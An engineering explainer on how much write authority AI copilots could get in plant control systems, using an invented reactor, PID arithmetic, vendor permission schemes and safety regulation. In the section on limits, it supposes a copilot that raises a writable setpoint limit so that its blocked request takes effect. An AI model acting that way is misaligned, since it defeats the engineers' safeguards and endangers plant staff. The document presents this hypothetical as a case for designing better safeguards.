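# Levels of write authority for AI copilots in plant control, from bounded setpoints to logic downloads

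## What a plant control system holds and what a write changes

Refineries, power stations and chemical plants run under a distributed control system (DCS), the networked controllers, operator screens and engineering stations that keep temperatures, pressures and flows where the plant needs them. The companies that build these systems are adding AI copilots, which are usually built on a language model and help operators and control engineers. A copilot that only reads data and gives advice changes nothing in the plant by itself. Some copilots may also be allowed to write, meaning change a value, setting or program in the control system. They could move a setpoint within fixed limits, retune a controller, alter alarms and configuration, or load new control logic. How much this matters depends on the type of write, because each type leaves different protections in place.

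### From sensor to valve

The basic unit of control is the loop. A sensor measures a property of the process, such as temperature, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, which is the target value, and computes a command for an actuator, most often a valve. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on industrial control, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

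A DCS spreads its loops over many controllers so that a single fault does less damage. A supervisory level above the local controllers sends them setpoints and collects their data. Loops can also be arranged in a cascade, where one loop supplies the setpoint of another. Operators monitor all of this on screens in the control room, where they answer alarms and change setpoints. Engineers build the control programs at a separate engineering station and load them into the controllers from there.

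A plant whose process could hurt people usually also has a safety instrumented system. This system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Traditionally it was entirely separate from the DCS, so that a failure in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, and that a vendor may combine them in one device. On such a plant, somebody has to check whether a tool with access to the DCS can also reach the safety system.

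The examples from here on use an invented plant. Liquid feed enters a reactor at 20 m³/h and gives off heat as it reacts. Cooling water carries the heat away, and a temperature controller opens the cooling valve when the reactor is too hot and closes it when the reactor is too cool. The temperature sensor covers 0 to 300 °C. The normal setpoint is 165 °C, and the engineers have limited it to between 150 and 180 °C. An alarm sounds at 185 °C. At 195 °C the safety instrumented system, which has its own temperature sensor, trips the plant by shutting off the feed. A second controller controls the feed flow, and its setpoint is limited to between 15 and 24 m³/h.

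### What one PID loop stores

The temperature controller is a PID controller, named for the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its arithmetic. PID has long been the dominant method of feedback control, and every commercial DCS includes it, according to Emerson's *Key Features of the DeltaV™ PID Function Block* (2022), a white paper on the company's DeltaV control system. In software, a PID controller is a function block, a standard unit with named parameters that people and other programs can read or write. The block may run in a DCS controller or, under a standard named FOUNDATION Fieldbus, inside a flowmeter or valve positioner out in the plant. One such device, described in the valve maker Samson's *Configuration and operation over FOUNDATION™ fieldbus*, takes 60 milliseconds to execute its PID block.

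For the example reactor the block holds roughly the following. The tuning values and the valve position are as invented as the rest.

| Stored item | Example value | What a write to it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 165 °C | The temperature the controller works toward |
| Setpoint limits | 150 and 180 °C | The range of setpoints the loop will use |
| Mode | Automatic | Who or what supplies the setpoint or the output |
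| Output | Cooling valve 40% open | The valve position itself |
| Tuning | Gain 2, integral time 300 s, derivative time 0 | How strongly and how fast the valve reacts |
| Alarm limits | High alarm at 185 °C | When the operator gets a warning |
| Scaling | 0 to 300 °C | The temperature that a given raw signal stands for |
| Wiring | Reactor sensor in, cooling valve out | Which measurement the block reads and which valve it moves |

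The textbook form of the calculation is

$$u = K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

where $u$ is the change in valve opening, $e$ the error (here the measured temperature minus the setpoint), $K$ the gain, $T_i$ the integral time and $T_d$ the derivative time. Real blocks add to this. The version in a device manual on ManualsOnline smooths the derivative term and adds a feedforward input, which lets the loop react to another measurement, say the feed flow, before the temperature has moved.

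Suppose the reactor drifts up to 168 °C, an error of 3 °C. People enter the numbers in degrees, but a block such as the one in Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* calculates in percent of the sensor's span, so on a 300-degree span this error counts as 1%. With a gain of 2, the cooling valve opens by 2 percentage points at once. The integral term then adds another 2 points every 300 seconds while the error stays the same, so after ten minutes the valve would have opened by 6 points in all.

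A write to the setpoint goes through the same arithmetic. If an operator changes the setpoint from 165 to 170 while the reactor is at 165, the error becomes minus 5 °C, or minus 1.7% of span. The valve closes by about 3.3 points and the reactor starts to warm. An engineer can reduce this initial valve movement. Emerson describes a DeltaV setting that scales the proportional response to a setpoint change anywhere from full to none. The write has changed the target, but the loop still controls the temperature, so the valve opens again if the temperature overshoots 170.

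A write to the output is much blunter. It takes effect in manual mode, in which the block leaves the valve wherever the operator puts it. Set the valve to 10% and it stays at 10%, however hot the reactor gets. Mode is the switch between these situations, and ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block*, from another device manual, goes through the choices:

- In manual, the operator sets the output.
- In automatic, the operator sets the setpoint and the block computes the output.
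- In cascade and remote cascade, the setpoint comes from elsewhere. For remote cascade that means a program outside the controller, which a related manual, ManualsOnline's *Rosemount Model 8800C Vortex Flowmeter with FOUNDATION Fieldbus*, describes as a host computer.
- In remote out, an outside program sets the output directly, much as an operator does in manual.

So one write to the mode can decide whether every later number from an outside program reaches the loop or does nothing.

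The mode also restricts which writes a block will accept. GE Energy's *FVP 110 Fieldbus Valve Positioner Manual* lists the setpoint as writable in automatic mode, the output as writable in manual, and the scaling as writable only when the block is out of service and not controlling anything. The factory defaults in the same table restrict very little. The setpoint limits are 0 and 100, the full default scale, and the setpoint can move at any speed. An engineer had to enter the limits of 150 and 180 that protect the example reactor.

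The same block holds the alarm limits and the values that move the valve. Besides the high alarm, there are usually high-high, low and low-low alarms, plus alarms on the gap between setpoint and measurement. A write to any of these limits changes when an operator is alerted to a problem but does not move the valve.

Scaling is easy to overlook. At 165 °C the sensor's signal is at 55% of its range, and the block can convert that to 165 only because it stores the range limits, 0 and 300. The wiring between blocks is even more basic. Engineers build a control application by connecting the outputs of some blocks to the inputs of others, then download the result to the controller. On many systems they make these connections by dragging lines between boxes on a screen.

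### Live values and the configuration database

Most of these items exist in two places. The controller holds the live values it is using to run the plant. The engineering station holds a configuration database, which records what the engineers intend each block to contain. A download copies from the database to the controller, and an upload copies from the controller to the database.

The two copies come to differ in ordinary use. If an engineer at the example plant finds the temperature loop too jumpy and lowers the live gain from 2 to 1.5, the database still holds 2. A setting determines what happens at the next download, and the DeltaV documentation that one user quotes in the forum thread *Configured values for DCC block not getting passed to controller after download* lists three options. The controller can keep a list of "critical" live values, keep those and the user-defined ones,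 or discard the live values and take everything from the database. Under the last option, the gain returns to 2 and the loop reacts a third more strongly than before the download, although nobody meant to retune it.

A download can also leave a live value unchanged when the engineer meant to change it, which is the problem that started the thread. An engineer there kept changing a time delay in the database and downloading it, but the live value stayed at 0. The delay was on the critical list, so every download preserved the old number. He switched the setting and the new value went through, but he was still puzzled that a delay counted as critical.

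Keeping the database current takes deliberate work. On Siemens's PCS 7, an engineer runs the Read Back command, which ManualsLib's *Reading data blocks and FBs from the SIMATIC station* recommends before archiving a project. On DeltaV, someone uploads the changed values from a list. A contributor to *Operator Functionality Control (Disallow Download, Allow Upload, Disallow DeltaV Operate Configure)* advises against giving operators that job, because every setpoint and mode change is added to the list, making it long, and most operators don't know the parameters well enough to pick the right ones.

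Writes from outside programs may never reach the upload list. Such programs commonly connect through OPC, a standard interface for reading and writing control-system values. In *Updating Alarm Priorities using OPCwatchit or Excel addin (cannot upload change)*, a DeltaV user had changed alarm priorities through OPC and couldn't find the change among the values to upload. Other users explained that, by default, DeltaV enters OPC writes in neither the upload list nor the event record. It once recorded them, but some sites send thousands of values this way, and the files grew until they filled the disk. A site can turn recording back on, but only for all OPC writes at once. These are experienced users' recollections of one vendor's system, and another DCS may behave differently. On a DeltaV system with default settings, a copilot that wrote through OPC would presumably leave the database out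 of date and no entry in the event record, so an engineer investigating a later upset would have to find the change some other way.

### Who writes today

Operators, control programs and engineers already write to plant control systems, under rules that keep their changes from conflicting. Operators change setpoints, modes and, in manual, outputs, many times a shift. A control program such as a startup sequence may step a reactor's setpoint up over several hours. In Rockwell Automation's *Program/Operator Control*, the program requests control of a block and keeps it until another request arrives, such as from an operator taking over at the screen. An engineer can also lock the block to the program so that nobody takes over by accident during a startup. Engineers write everything else, from tuning to wiring.

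Permissions determine which values each user can change. DeltaV checks a user's write against a lock on the specific field, then a lock on the parameter, then a default, according to the documentation quoted in *I'm attempting to lock down the following items to operators*. The engineers at the example plant could therefore let operators change the temperature setpoint but allow only themselves to change the 185 °C alarm limit.

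A copilot with write access would join this list. Products from Emerson and Honeywell show most clearly what a copilot without write access does. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five Ovation AI Agents for power and water plants, to launch in the fall, with 28 more planned. One works out why a startup sequence has stalled. Another finds loops that oscillate or are poorly tuned and sends recommendations to engineers for review. Emerson describes the agents as "taking action with human approval", and its *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* places the company's AI beside the control system and outside the control loop. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant forecasts alarms and suggests responses. Honeywell (2025) reported that, in a pilot on one unit of TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, the product forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm.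 When the product went on general sale in March 2026, Honeywell (2026) put the average across its pilots at 5 to 10 minutes. Both figures come from Honeywell, which published no count of false or missed warnings with them. An operator would want that count before trusting the forecasts.

That is still the usual arrangement as of December 2026. Most AI products sold to control rooms only make recommendations, and a few AI systems write setpoints on running plants. Vendors are moving toward the second group. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, which makes automated decisions and acts on the operator's behalf, after a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The company did not specify which values the software may change, so its level of authority is hard to judge. Honeywell's Forge Cognition followed in October with manual,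 semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, though the uses that Honeywell (2026) lists for it are mostly in buildings. Honeywell says a refinery version, due to start at Dangote's plant in Lekki, Nigeria, goes beyond monitoring, but the functions the company describes are mainly finding bottlenecks and recommending actions. The December announcement from Emerson (2026) covers agents that carry out tasks in process-simulation and refinery-planning software, where an error would affect a plan or model before it could reach plant equipment.

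## Four levels of authority and how to sort a write into them

A plant that gives a copilot write access has to decide how much of the existing authority to hand over. Four levels cover most of the choices:

1. Setpoint moves inside an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which engineers allow the plant to run on purpose. On the example reactor, the copilot could ask for any temperature from 150 to 180 °C.
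2. Tuning. The copilot could change the gain, integral time and derivative time of the temperature controller.
3. Alarm and configuration changes. These include the 185 °C alarm limit, the setpoint limits, the scaling, the modes a block may enter, and other settings that normally stay the same from day to day.
4. Logic downloads. The copilot could load new or changed control programs into the controller, including the wiring between blocks.

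The levels are separate permissions, so a plant could let a copilot retune loops without letting it move a setpoint. At higher levels, a mistaken write can remove more protection. Logic downloads are the highest level because a new program can include its own limits, tuning and alarms.

### Four tests for a write

An engineer can start by asking which protections still work after the write. If the copilot moves the setpoint from 165 to 175 °C, the loop keeps controlling the temperature, and the setpoint limit, the alarm and the trip still apply. Bad tuning weakens the loop, and the temperature may swing widely around a sensible setpoint, but the alarm and the trip still work. A configuration change can remove the alarm or the setpoint limits while the loop looks normal. A bad logic download can stop everything the controller does, leaving only the safety instrumented system and any mechanical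 protection, such as a relief valve.

The safety system counts as a safeguard here only if the copilot cannot write to it. Some products make such writes harder. In the forum thread *Restrict SIS Online Changes*, a contributor explains that version 14 of Emerson's DeltaV prevents changes to the trip limit, the trip direction and the number of votes needed for a trip while the safety controller is locked. Some writes, such as a reset, still go through.

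Another test is whether the write can change a limit on other writes. These limits include the 180 °C setpoint limit, the list of modes a block may enter, and the permissions on a user's account.

The levels also differ in how soon the effects of a write appear. A setpoint write moves the valve within one controller cycle, and the temperature follows over minutes. A new gain may have no visible effect until something disturbs the reactor. A wrong alarm limit can go unnoticed for months, until the reactor overheats. New logic may look fine until the controller reaches the step that contains the mistake, and if that step handles a cooling failure, it won't get a real test until the cooling fails.

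Finally, someone may have to undo the write. To undo a setpoint change, an operator enters the old number. To undo a tuning or configuration change, an engineer first has to know that the value changed and what it was before, and the configuration database may be out of date. For fieldbus blocks, ManualsLib's *PID Control Block Parameter List* includes a revision counter that goes up whenever someone changes a block's static data. The list's storage codes appear to class the gain, scaling and setpoint limits as static, but not the setpoint, so a jump in the counter could reveal an unannounced tuning or configuration write, though not the old value. To undo a download, engineers reload the previous program, but by then the plant may no longer be in the state it was in when that program last ran. Undoing a write never reverses the effects it has already had, such as six hours of off-grade product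 from the reactor at 180 °C.

### A limit does not bind anyone who can write it

The test about limits matters most. Suppose the plant lets the copilot write the temperature setpoint and also the high setpoint limit, because adding the limit seems like a small change. The copilot writes 190 °C to the setpoint, and the block holds it at 180. The copilot then raises the limit to 190 and writes the setpoint again. Each write was permitted, but the setpoint is now 190, above the alarm limit.

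In symbols, the block enforces

$$s \le H \quad\text{and}\quad H \le H_{\max}$$

where $s$ is the setpoint, $H$ the high limit stored in the block and $H_{\max}$ the highest value the block accepts for that limit. If only engineers can write $H$, the copilot's ceiling is 180 °C. If the copilot can write $H$, its ceiling is $H_{\max}$. The parameter list from ManualsLib appears to accept setpoint limits up to 10% beyond the ends of the sensor's scale, which on the example reactor would be 330 °C. The trip at 195 would act long before that, but it would then be the only automatic protection left.

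All of this could happen through ordinary troubleshooting by a copilot that isn't hostile. If a limit kept its request from taking effect and the limit was writable, the copilot might change the limit.

The other tests apply to one write at a time. This one covers what the copilot can do with several writes in a row, so its result can override theirs. A setpoint change is mild because the limits still apply afterward, which is no longer true if the same copilot can change the limits.

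A copilot can safely adjust a limit if the adjustment itself has fixed bounds. If engineers let it set $H$ only between 170 and 180 °C, the setpoint ceiling never rises above 180 °C. But even tightening a limit can cause trouble. Raising the low limit from 150 to 170 °C, for example, stops an operator from lowering the setpoint to 160 °C when the reactor needs cooling.

### Where the order is open to doubt

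A bad setpoint can do harm sooner than a bad alarm limit. If the copilot moves the setpoint from 165 to 180 °C in one step, the cooling valve immediately closes from 40% to 30% open and then keeps closing. The reactor starts to heat up within minutes. If the copilot instead moves the alarm limit from 185 to 194 °C, nothing happens to the reactor. But if the cooling fails some months later and the temperature climbs by 1 °C a minute, the operator gets one minute between alarm and trip instead of ten.

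A tuning change can also be milder than a setpoint move. If the gain is cut from 2 to 1.8, the valve first responds to a 3 °C drift by moving 1.8 points instead of 2. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, which is trivial compared with the effect of the 15-degree setpoint step.

The levels rank writes by what is left to catch a mistake, not by how much damage each write can do or how fast. When the setpoint goes to 180, the operator sees the temperature rise, and the loop, the alarm and the trip are all still working. Changing the alarm limit removes one of those protections, usually without anybody noticing. Setpoint authority can still cause harm even though it is the first level, so the whole range it allows has to be safe. The order between tuning and configuration is the weakest part of the scheme, since a badly wrong gain can upset a reactor that a slightly wrong alarm limit would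 never disturb. Configuration still comes after tuning because it includes the limits that help catch mistakes.

### Sorting writes on the example reactor

The table applies three of the tests to thirteen writes. Each write's level, in the last column, depends mostly on whether it removes a limit or another protection.

| Write | Does it remove a limit or protection? | When the effect shows | How to undo it | Level |
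|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint, 165 to 170 °C | No | Minutes | Enter 165 | 1, setpoint |
| Feed setpoint, 20 to 23 m³/h | No | Minutes | Enter 20 | 1, setpoint |
| Recipe temperature, 165 to 172 °C | No, if the same setpoint limits apply when the recipe runs | At the next run | Correct it before the run | 1, setpoint |
| Mode, remote cascade to automatic | No, it takes the outside program off the loop | At once | Change the mode back | 1, setpoint |
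| Gain, 2 to 1.5 | No, but the loop reacts more weakly | At the next disturbance | Enter 2 | 2, tuning |
| Mode, automatic to manual | Yes, the loop stops correcting the temperature | When the reactor next drifts | Return to automatic | 3, configuration |
| Output in manual, valve 40% to 10% open | The setpoint limits have no effect on it | Minutes | Reopen the valve and wait for the reactor to cool | 3, configuration |
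| High setpoint limit, 180 to 190 °C | Yes | At the next setpoint above 180 | Restore the limit, then check the setpoint | 3, configuration |
| High alarm limit, 185 to 194 °C | Yes, most of the warning time | At the next overheating | Restore 185 | 3, configuration |
| Shelving the high alarm for an hour | Yes, for that hour | Only if the reactor overheats in that hour | Unshelve it | 3, configuration |
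| Sensor scaling | Yes, it changes the real temperature behind every limit | At once | Restore the range | 3, configuration |
| Direction of control action | Yes, the loop pushes the temperature the wrong way | At the next drift | Restore the setting | 3, configuration |
| Download that rewires the sensor input | Potentially every limit in the controller | At the download or later | Reload the old program | 4, logic |

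Mode is the most awkward entry because changing it looks like routine operator work. For a copilot, the authority a mode change needs depends on its direction. Switching from remote cascade to automatic hands the setpoint back to the operator. Switching from automatic to manual disables the loop and some protections. According to NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, the block's high and low output limits apply only "in modes other than manual". NI also notes that in an analog output block, which drives the valve, remote output mode bypasses both the setpoint limits and the limit on how fast the setpoint can move.

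A plant can restrict which modes a block accepts. A reply in the forum thread *Control Module Lock* suggests permitting only cascade mode on a valve, so that operators can't change its mode from the screen. But the list of permitted modes is also writable, so under the limit test it belongs with configuration.

Writing the output in manual does not change any stored limit, but it depends on the mode change that disabled the loop, so the table groups the two together.

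NI's list includes a similar trap called bypass. If an engineer has enabled it, the PID block stops controlling and sends its setpoint straight to the output as a percentage of scale. A setpoint of 165 °C on a scale of 0 to 300 would then open the cooling valve to 55%, whatever the temperature. A copilot with only setpoint permission would be moving the valve directly, and raising the setpoint would cool the reactor instead of warming it.

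Vendors often treat alarm shelving, which hides an alarm for a limited time, as operator work. In Rockwell Automation's alarm security example, floor supervisors can suppress and disable alarms while the plant runs but can't edit the alarm settings. That distinction makes sense for people, who know when they shelve a nuisance alarm that they have to watch the reading themselves. A copilot that shelves a high alarm removes the operator's warning, so it is safer to treat shelving by a copilot as an alarm change with an expiry time.

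A recipe is the stored list of values a control program uses to make one product. The program copies those values into the control loops when the batch runs, so the level of a recipe write depends on where the value ends up. A reaction temperature becomes a setpoint, so the setpoint limits can still constrain it. If the recipe also stores alarm limits, changing one of them is an alarm change, even if it looks harmless on the recipe screen.

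Writes that change permissions fall outside the four levels. An account that can make them could grant itself all four levels, so no copilot should have that right.

### How control systems already grade writes

Vendors and standards bodies sorted writes into categories long before copilots existed, and their categories partly match these four levels. The closest match is GRANT_DENY, a Fieldbus parameter in each function block. According to ManualsLib, its options control the access of host computers and local panels to the block's operating, tuning and alarm parameters, which roughly correspond to the first three levels.

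The GRANT_DENY parameter may not protect anything in practice. NI says its device doesn't use the parameter to restrict access and provides it only for host applications, which can read it and decide whether to comply. A Fisher flowmeter manual lists it as "Not used by the device." In GE Energy's description, a user requests access by setting the GRANT bits for the intended operations, then checks the DENY bits to see whether they took effect. ManualsLib also lists GRANT_DENY as writable, so even a device that enforced it would have to stop the copilot from writing to it.

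NI's device has write locks that give stronger protection. A software lock blocks writes to all static configuration parameters. A hardware lock adds a switch on the back of the device. Once the switch is on, nobody can change the configuration over the network, including the setting that selects the lock.

A DCS has its own access levels. ABB's *System 800xA 5.1 Administration and Security* describes separate permissions to operate, tune and configure. By default, operators control the process but don't tune or configure it. Application engineers tune and configure, but they have no operator role by default and so can't do everything an operator can. System engineers handle servers, users and security. An engineer can also set a special permission for individual objects. ABB gives the example of a few emergency shutdown valves that only selected operators may move.

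According to ABB's manual, members of the Administrators group work with the security system switched off, so a copilot running under such an account would have all four levels of authority, regardless of what anyone intended. ABB also separates roles, which determine what a user sees on the screen, from permissions, which determine what the user can change. Hiding a menu therefore doesn't restrict a program that never uses the menu. DeltaV users ran into the same problem in the thread *add a security lock associated to value of the alarm priority field*, where one user proposed a change to the operator display that would stop unauthorized people from disabling an alarm, but pointed out that anyone with engineering access and the right key could still disable it.

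Other products draw the lines in different places:

- ManualsHive's *User Roles* covers a tool for configuring field devices. Operators can only read parameters, maintenance staff can write them, and only planning engineers can change the configuration or download. But a user with administrator or service rights gets full access even in the role of observer.
- WinCC OA's *User Authorization in the StdLib*, for a supervisory control package, asks for normal operator rights to send commands and advanced operator rights to change parameters.
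- In Siemens's PCS 7, according to ManualsLib's *Operating and monitoring SFCs*, the displays for automatic sequences accept any operator input if nobody has configured users.

Vendor categories can also combine writes from different levels. In the thread *Parameter Lock*, a DeltaV user asks how to stop operators from changing alarm limits, and the reply is that they are probably under the "Tuning" lock by default. If so, a plant that gave its copilot the tuning key would also have let it change the 185 °C alarm limit. An engineer can move the alarm limits to a different lock, but has to know to do so. In *Locking parameters to operators*, another user could lock the alarm limits only by also locking setpoint changes and the horn-silence button, apparently because DeltaV checks field locks first.

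OPC UA, the successor to the older OPC interface, has standard roles. In the OPC Foundation's *Roles*, an operator may write some live data, an engineer may read and write configuration data, and a separate security administrator changes security settings. In its example, a user named Joe can write a setpoint from his operator station but can't disable a device. Root, a supervisor, can't write the setpoint and can disable the device only when connected on the server machine itself. Joe loses his operator role if he connects through another program, so a plant could use the same mechanism to give a copilot fewer rights than the operator it assists. However, the server combines the permissions of all the roles a user holds, so one permissive role can allow what several stricter ones don't.

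These roles are loosely defined. The definition doesn't settle whether a controller's gain is live data or configuration, and it has no separate category for tuning. OPC Labs' *OPC UA Well-Known Roles*, which rewrites the definitions as a table, calls both the original and its own version "quite imprecise". The OPC Foundation also acknowledges that servers may implement all, some or none of the role mechanisms. The clearest boundary is around safety. In the extension for field equipment, OPC Foundation's *Well Known Roles* explicitly keeps safety configuration away from the role that changes other settings. For the 2025 international edition, iTeh Standards' *OPC unified architecture* lists an audit event for changes to the rules that assign roles, so a server that supports it can record when someone widens a copilot's access.

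IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control, requires a control system to enforce its users' permissions so that a plant can separate duties and give each user only the access the job needs. This requirement covers people at the lowest of the four security levels, and from the second level up it also covers software, which would include a copilot. The highest level adds dual approval, which requires two people to agree to any action that could seriously affect the process. The plant still has to decide which values each role may write.

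All of these schemes control which variables a user can write, but mostly don't limit the numbers written to them. An account with permission to write the temperature setpoint can set it to 250 °C as well as 170 °C. Particle accelerator engineers discussed this problem on a mailing list when one of them asked whether write permissions were enough to make machine-learning control safe. Einstein-Curtis (2023), in *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, replied that he liked permissions for catching configuration errors but didn't want them as the primary safeguard. He preferred a controller that can't output anything damaging.

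### Management of change

US process-safety rules make nearly the same distinction as the limit test. They cover plants with enough of a highly hazardous chemical to cause a catastrophe and require management of change, a written procedure for reviewing and approving a change before anyone makes it. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, writes in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that operators need the flexibility to work within established limits on pressure, temperature and flow. Operation outside those limits requires review and approval. OSHA also counts "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks as equipment changes.

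In the example reactor, moving a setpoint from 165 to 170 °C needs no review, but a new alarm limit or a logic download does. OSHA doesn't mention controller tuning in this guidance, so each plant has to decide how to handle it. A checklist reviewed by an authorized person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, and that seems reasonable for a small gain adjustment. Temporary changes also need review. OSHA wants a time limit on each one and blames such changes for a number of past catastrophes, which is another reason not to let a copilot shelve alarms freely.

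The Environmental Protection Agency's management-of-change rule, which parallels OSHA's and is reproduced in J. J. Keller's *management of change* (2024), requires a plant to consider several things before making a change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it. OSHA (2009) told its inspectors to consider a citation whenever an employer makes a change without written procedures to manage it. A copilot that rewrote alarm limits on its own initiative would presumably expose the employer to such a citation, unless the plant had already reviewed and approved the range in which it could act. Connecting the copilot to the control system would probably need a review too.

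The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which the regulation, as reproduced by OMB.report, defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. OSHA (2006) confirmed that such a replacement needs neither a management-of-change review nor a file to prove that it qualified. The exemption suits a worn part swapped for an identical one. It is harder to apply to a number in a controller, and a plant would be stretching it to exempt a copilot's configuration changes. For safety systems, the US standard ANSI/ISA-84, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, also calls for procedures to document, review and approve modifications.

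### The December 2025 joint guidance

The most direct official advice on AI that writes to control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on December 3, 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the document, operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including a DCS.

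The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. They suggest passing a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. For active AI, they advise limiting control without a human in the loop and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

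Rather than ban AI from "actively updating control logic", they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or state changes that create points where a person can intervene. In the example reactor, new logic might wait for an engineer's approval before it takes control of the cooling valve. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because the models can produce plausible but false information.

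The guidance has no graded scale for the writes in between. A copilot that moves a setpoint by 2 °C inside fixed limits and one that rewrites the limits are both active AI, and the general advice to keep a human in the loop applies equally to both. A plant that followed this advice literally might ask an operator to approve hundreds of small setpoint moves, and the operator could easily start approving them without thinking. The agencies also write that the guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligations, so at a US plant that handles highly hazardous chemicals, management of change is still the binding rule for a copilot's alarm or logic change.

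## How a controller limits a setpoint

Setpoint authority is the lowest of the four levels because the plant's limits are supposed to apply even after the write, but the controller may not enforce them on setpoints written by an outside program. On many systems, the high and low limits apply to those setpoints only if an engineer has switched on an option, and the rate limit doesn't apply at all.

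### From the written number to the valve

A setpoint goes through several steps before it affects the valve. In a typical PID block they run in roughly this order:

1. The mode decides whether the setpoint comes from the operator, another block or an outside program.
2. High and low limits keep the setpoint within a range.
3. A rate limit controls how fast it may move toward the new value.
4. In some blocks, a filter smooths the movement.
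5. The PID calculation compares the result, called the working setpoint, with the measurement.
6. Output limits restrict the valve command.

Let $r$ be the requested setpoint, $L$ and $H$ the low and high limits, $\Delta t$ the time between two executions of the block, $R_{\text{up}}$ and $R_{\text{down}}$ the fastest permitted rise and fall, $T$ the filter's time constant, and $v$ the calculated valve command with limits $U_L$ and $U_H$. The usual formulas are:

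- High and low limits: $c = \min(H, \max(L, r))$
- Rate limit: $s_k = s_{k-1} + \min(R_{\text{up}}\,\Delta t,\ \max(-R_{\text{down}}\,\Delta t,\ c - s_{k-1}))$
- Filter: $f_k = f_{k-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta t/T})(s_k - f_{k-1})$
- Output limits: $u = \min(U_H, \max(U_L, v))$

Makers of fieldbus equipment mostly share one set of parameter names, which Emerson's DeltaV also uses. Rockwell's PPID block has its own.

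| Step | Fieldbus blocks and DeltaV | Rockwell PPID |
|---|---|---|
| Source | SP, CAS_IN or RCAS_IN | OSet_SP, PSet_SP, XSet_SP or Inp_CascSP |
| High and low limits | SP_HI_LIM, SP_LO_LIM | Cfg_SPHiLim, Cfg_SPLoLim |
| Rate limits | SP_RATE_UP, SP_RATE_DN | Cfg_SPRoCIncrLim, Cfg_SPRoCDecrLim |
| Filter | SP_FTIME (DeltaV) | None described |
| Working setpoint | SP_WRK, reported to an outside program as RCAS_OUT | Val_SP |
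| Output limits | OUT_HI_LIM, OUT_LO_LIM | Cfg_CVHiLim, Cfg_CVLoLim |

A program that writes a setpoint should also read the working setpoint, because the value it requested and the value in use can differ for a long time. Fisher describes RCAS_OUT as the setpoint after ramping, filtering and limiting, which the block sends back so that the outside program can respond when the setpoint hits a limit. Rockwell Automation's *PPID setpoint source and clamping limits* shows the target before ramping and the current setpoint after ramping as separate values on the engineer's screen. A copilot that checked only its own request might mistake a reactor held at 180 °C for a loop failing to reach 250 °C, and try to fix it some other way.

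### High and low limits

Controllers differ in how they handle an out-of-range setpoint. Rockwell Automation's PPID block clamps it to the nearest permitted value, so a request for 250 °C on the example reactor becomes 180 °C. In *ControlCare Application Designer*, a 2010 manual on function blocks from the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, the invalid entry is refused and reverts to the last valid setpoint, so the reactor would stay at 165 °C. Yokogawa's manual for its FVX110 fieldbus device states only that nobody can set a value above the high limit, which could mean clamping or refusal.

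Clamping suits a request that is barely out of range, such as 181 °C. It seems the worse choice for a request of 250 °C, because a value that far out of range suggests a fault in the program that sent it, and clamping still moves the reactor temperature 15 degrees in response.

The best-known case of an absurd setpoint comes from the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021 the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that an intruder had used remote-access software to raise the plant's sodium hydroxide setpoint from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The plant adds sodium hydroxide to control the water's acidity. An operator saw the change on his screen and promptly put the old value back.

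In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, called it a non-event and blamed an employee's mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. The number entered, 11,100, is 100 with two extra 1s in front, which is consistent with a typing mistake but doesn't prove one.

A simple clamp would have worked in either case. With a high limit of, say, 200 ppm that the writer couldn't change, the setpoint could at most have doubled, whether an intruder, a clumsy employee or a faulty program entered 11,100. The clamp would still have accepted a wrong dose of 190 ppm, so the protection depends on the limit the engineers choose.

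### Rate limits and filters

A rate limit gives people time to notice a bad setpoint. If the example reactor's setpoint may rise by only 0.5 °C a minute, a move from 165 to 180 takes half an hour, and an operator can cancel it at any point.

The units are easy to get wrong. Endress+Hauser's block and DeltaV both express the rate in measurement units per second, so an engineer who wants 0.5 °C a minute has to enter about 0.0083. Entering 0.5 would move the setpoint the 15 degrees in 30 seconds. Yokogawa describes its limit as the largest change per execution of the block, so 0.0083 gives 0.5 °C a minute if the block runs once a second, but 1 °C a minute if it runs twice a second. Endress+Hauser's parameter lists also swap the descriptions of the upward and downward limits, contradicting the explanation elsewhere in the manual. An engineer can catch all these mistakes by making a small setpoint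 change and timing it.

A rate limit of zero means no limit in Endress+Hauser's block, DeltaV and Rockwell's PPID, although someone might enter it to keep the setpoint from moving. Zero is Rockwell's default, so a new PPID block lets the setpoint jump until an engineer enters a nonzero rate.

Rockwell's ramp also pauses whenever the gap between the setpoint and the measurement exceeds a value the engineer chooses. If that value is 3 °C and the reactor can't keep up, the setpoint holds until the temperature is back within 3 °C of it. The default is 100, which is so large that it would never pause any ramp that matters on the example reactor.

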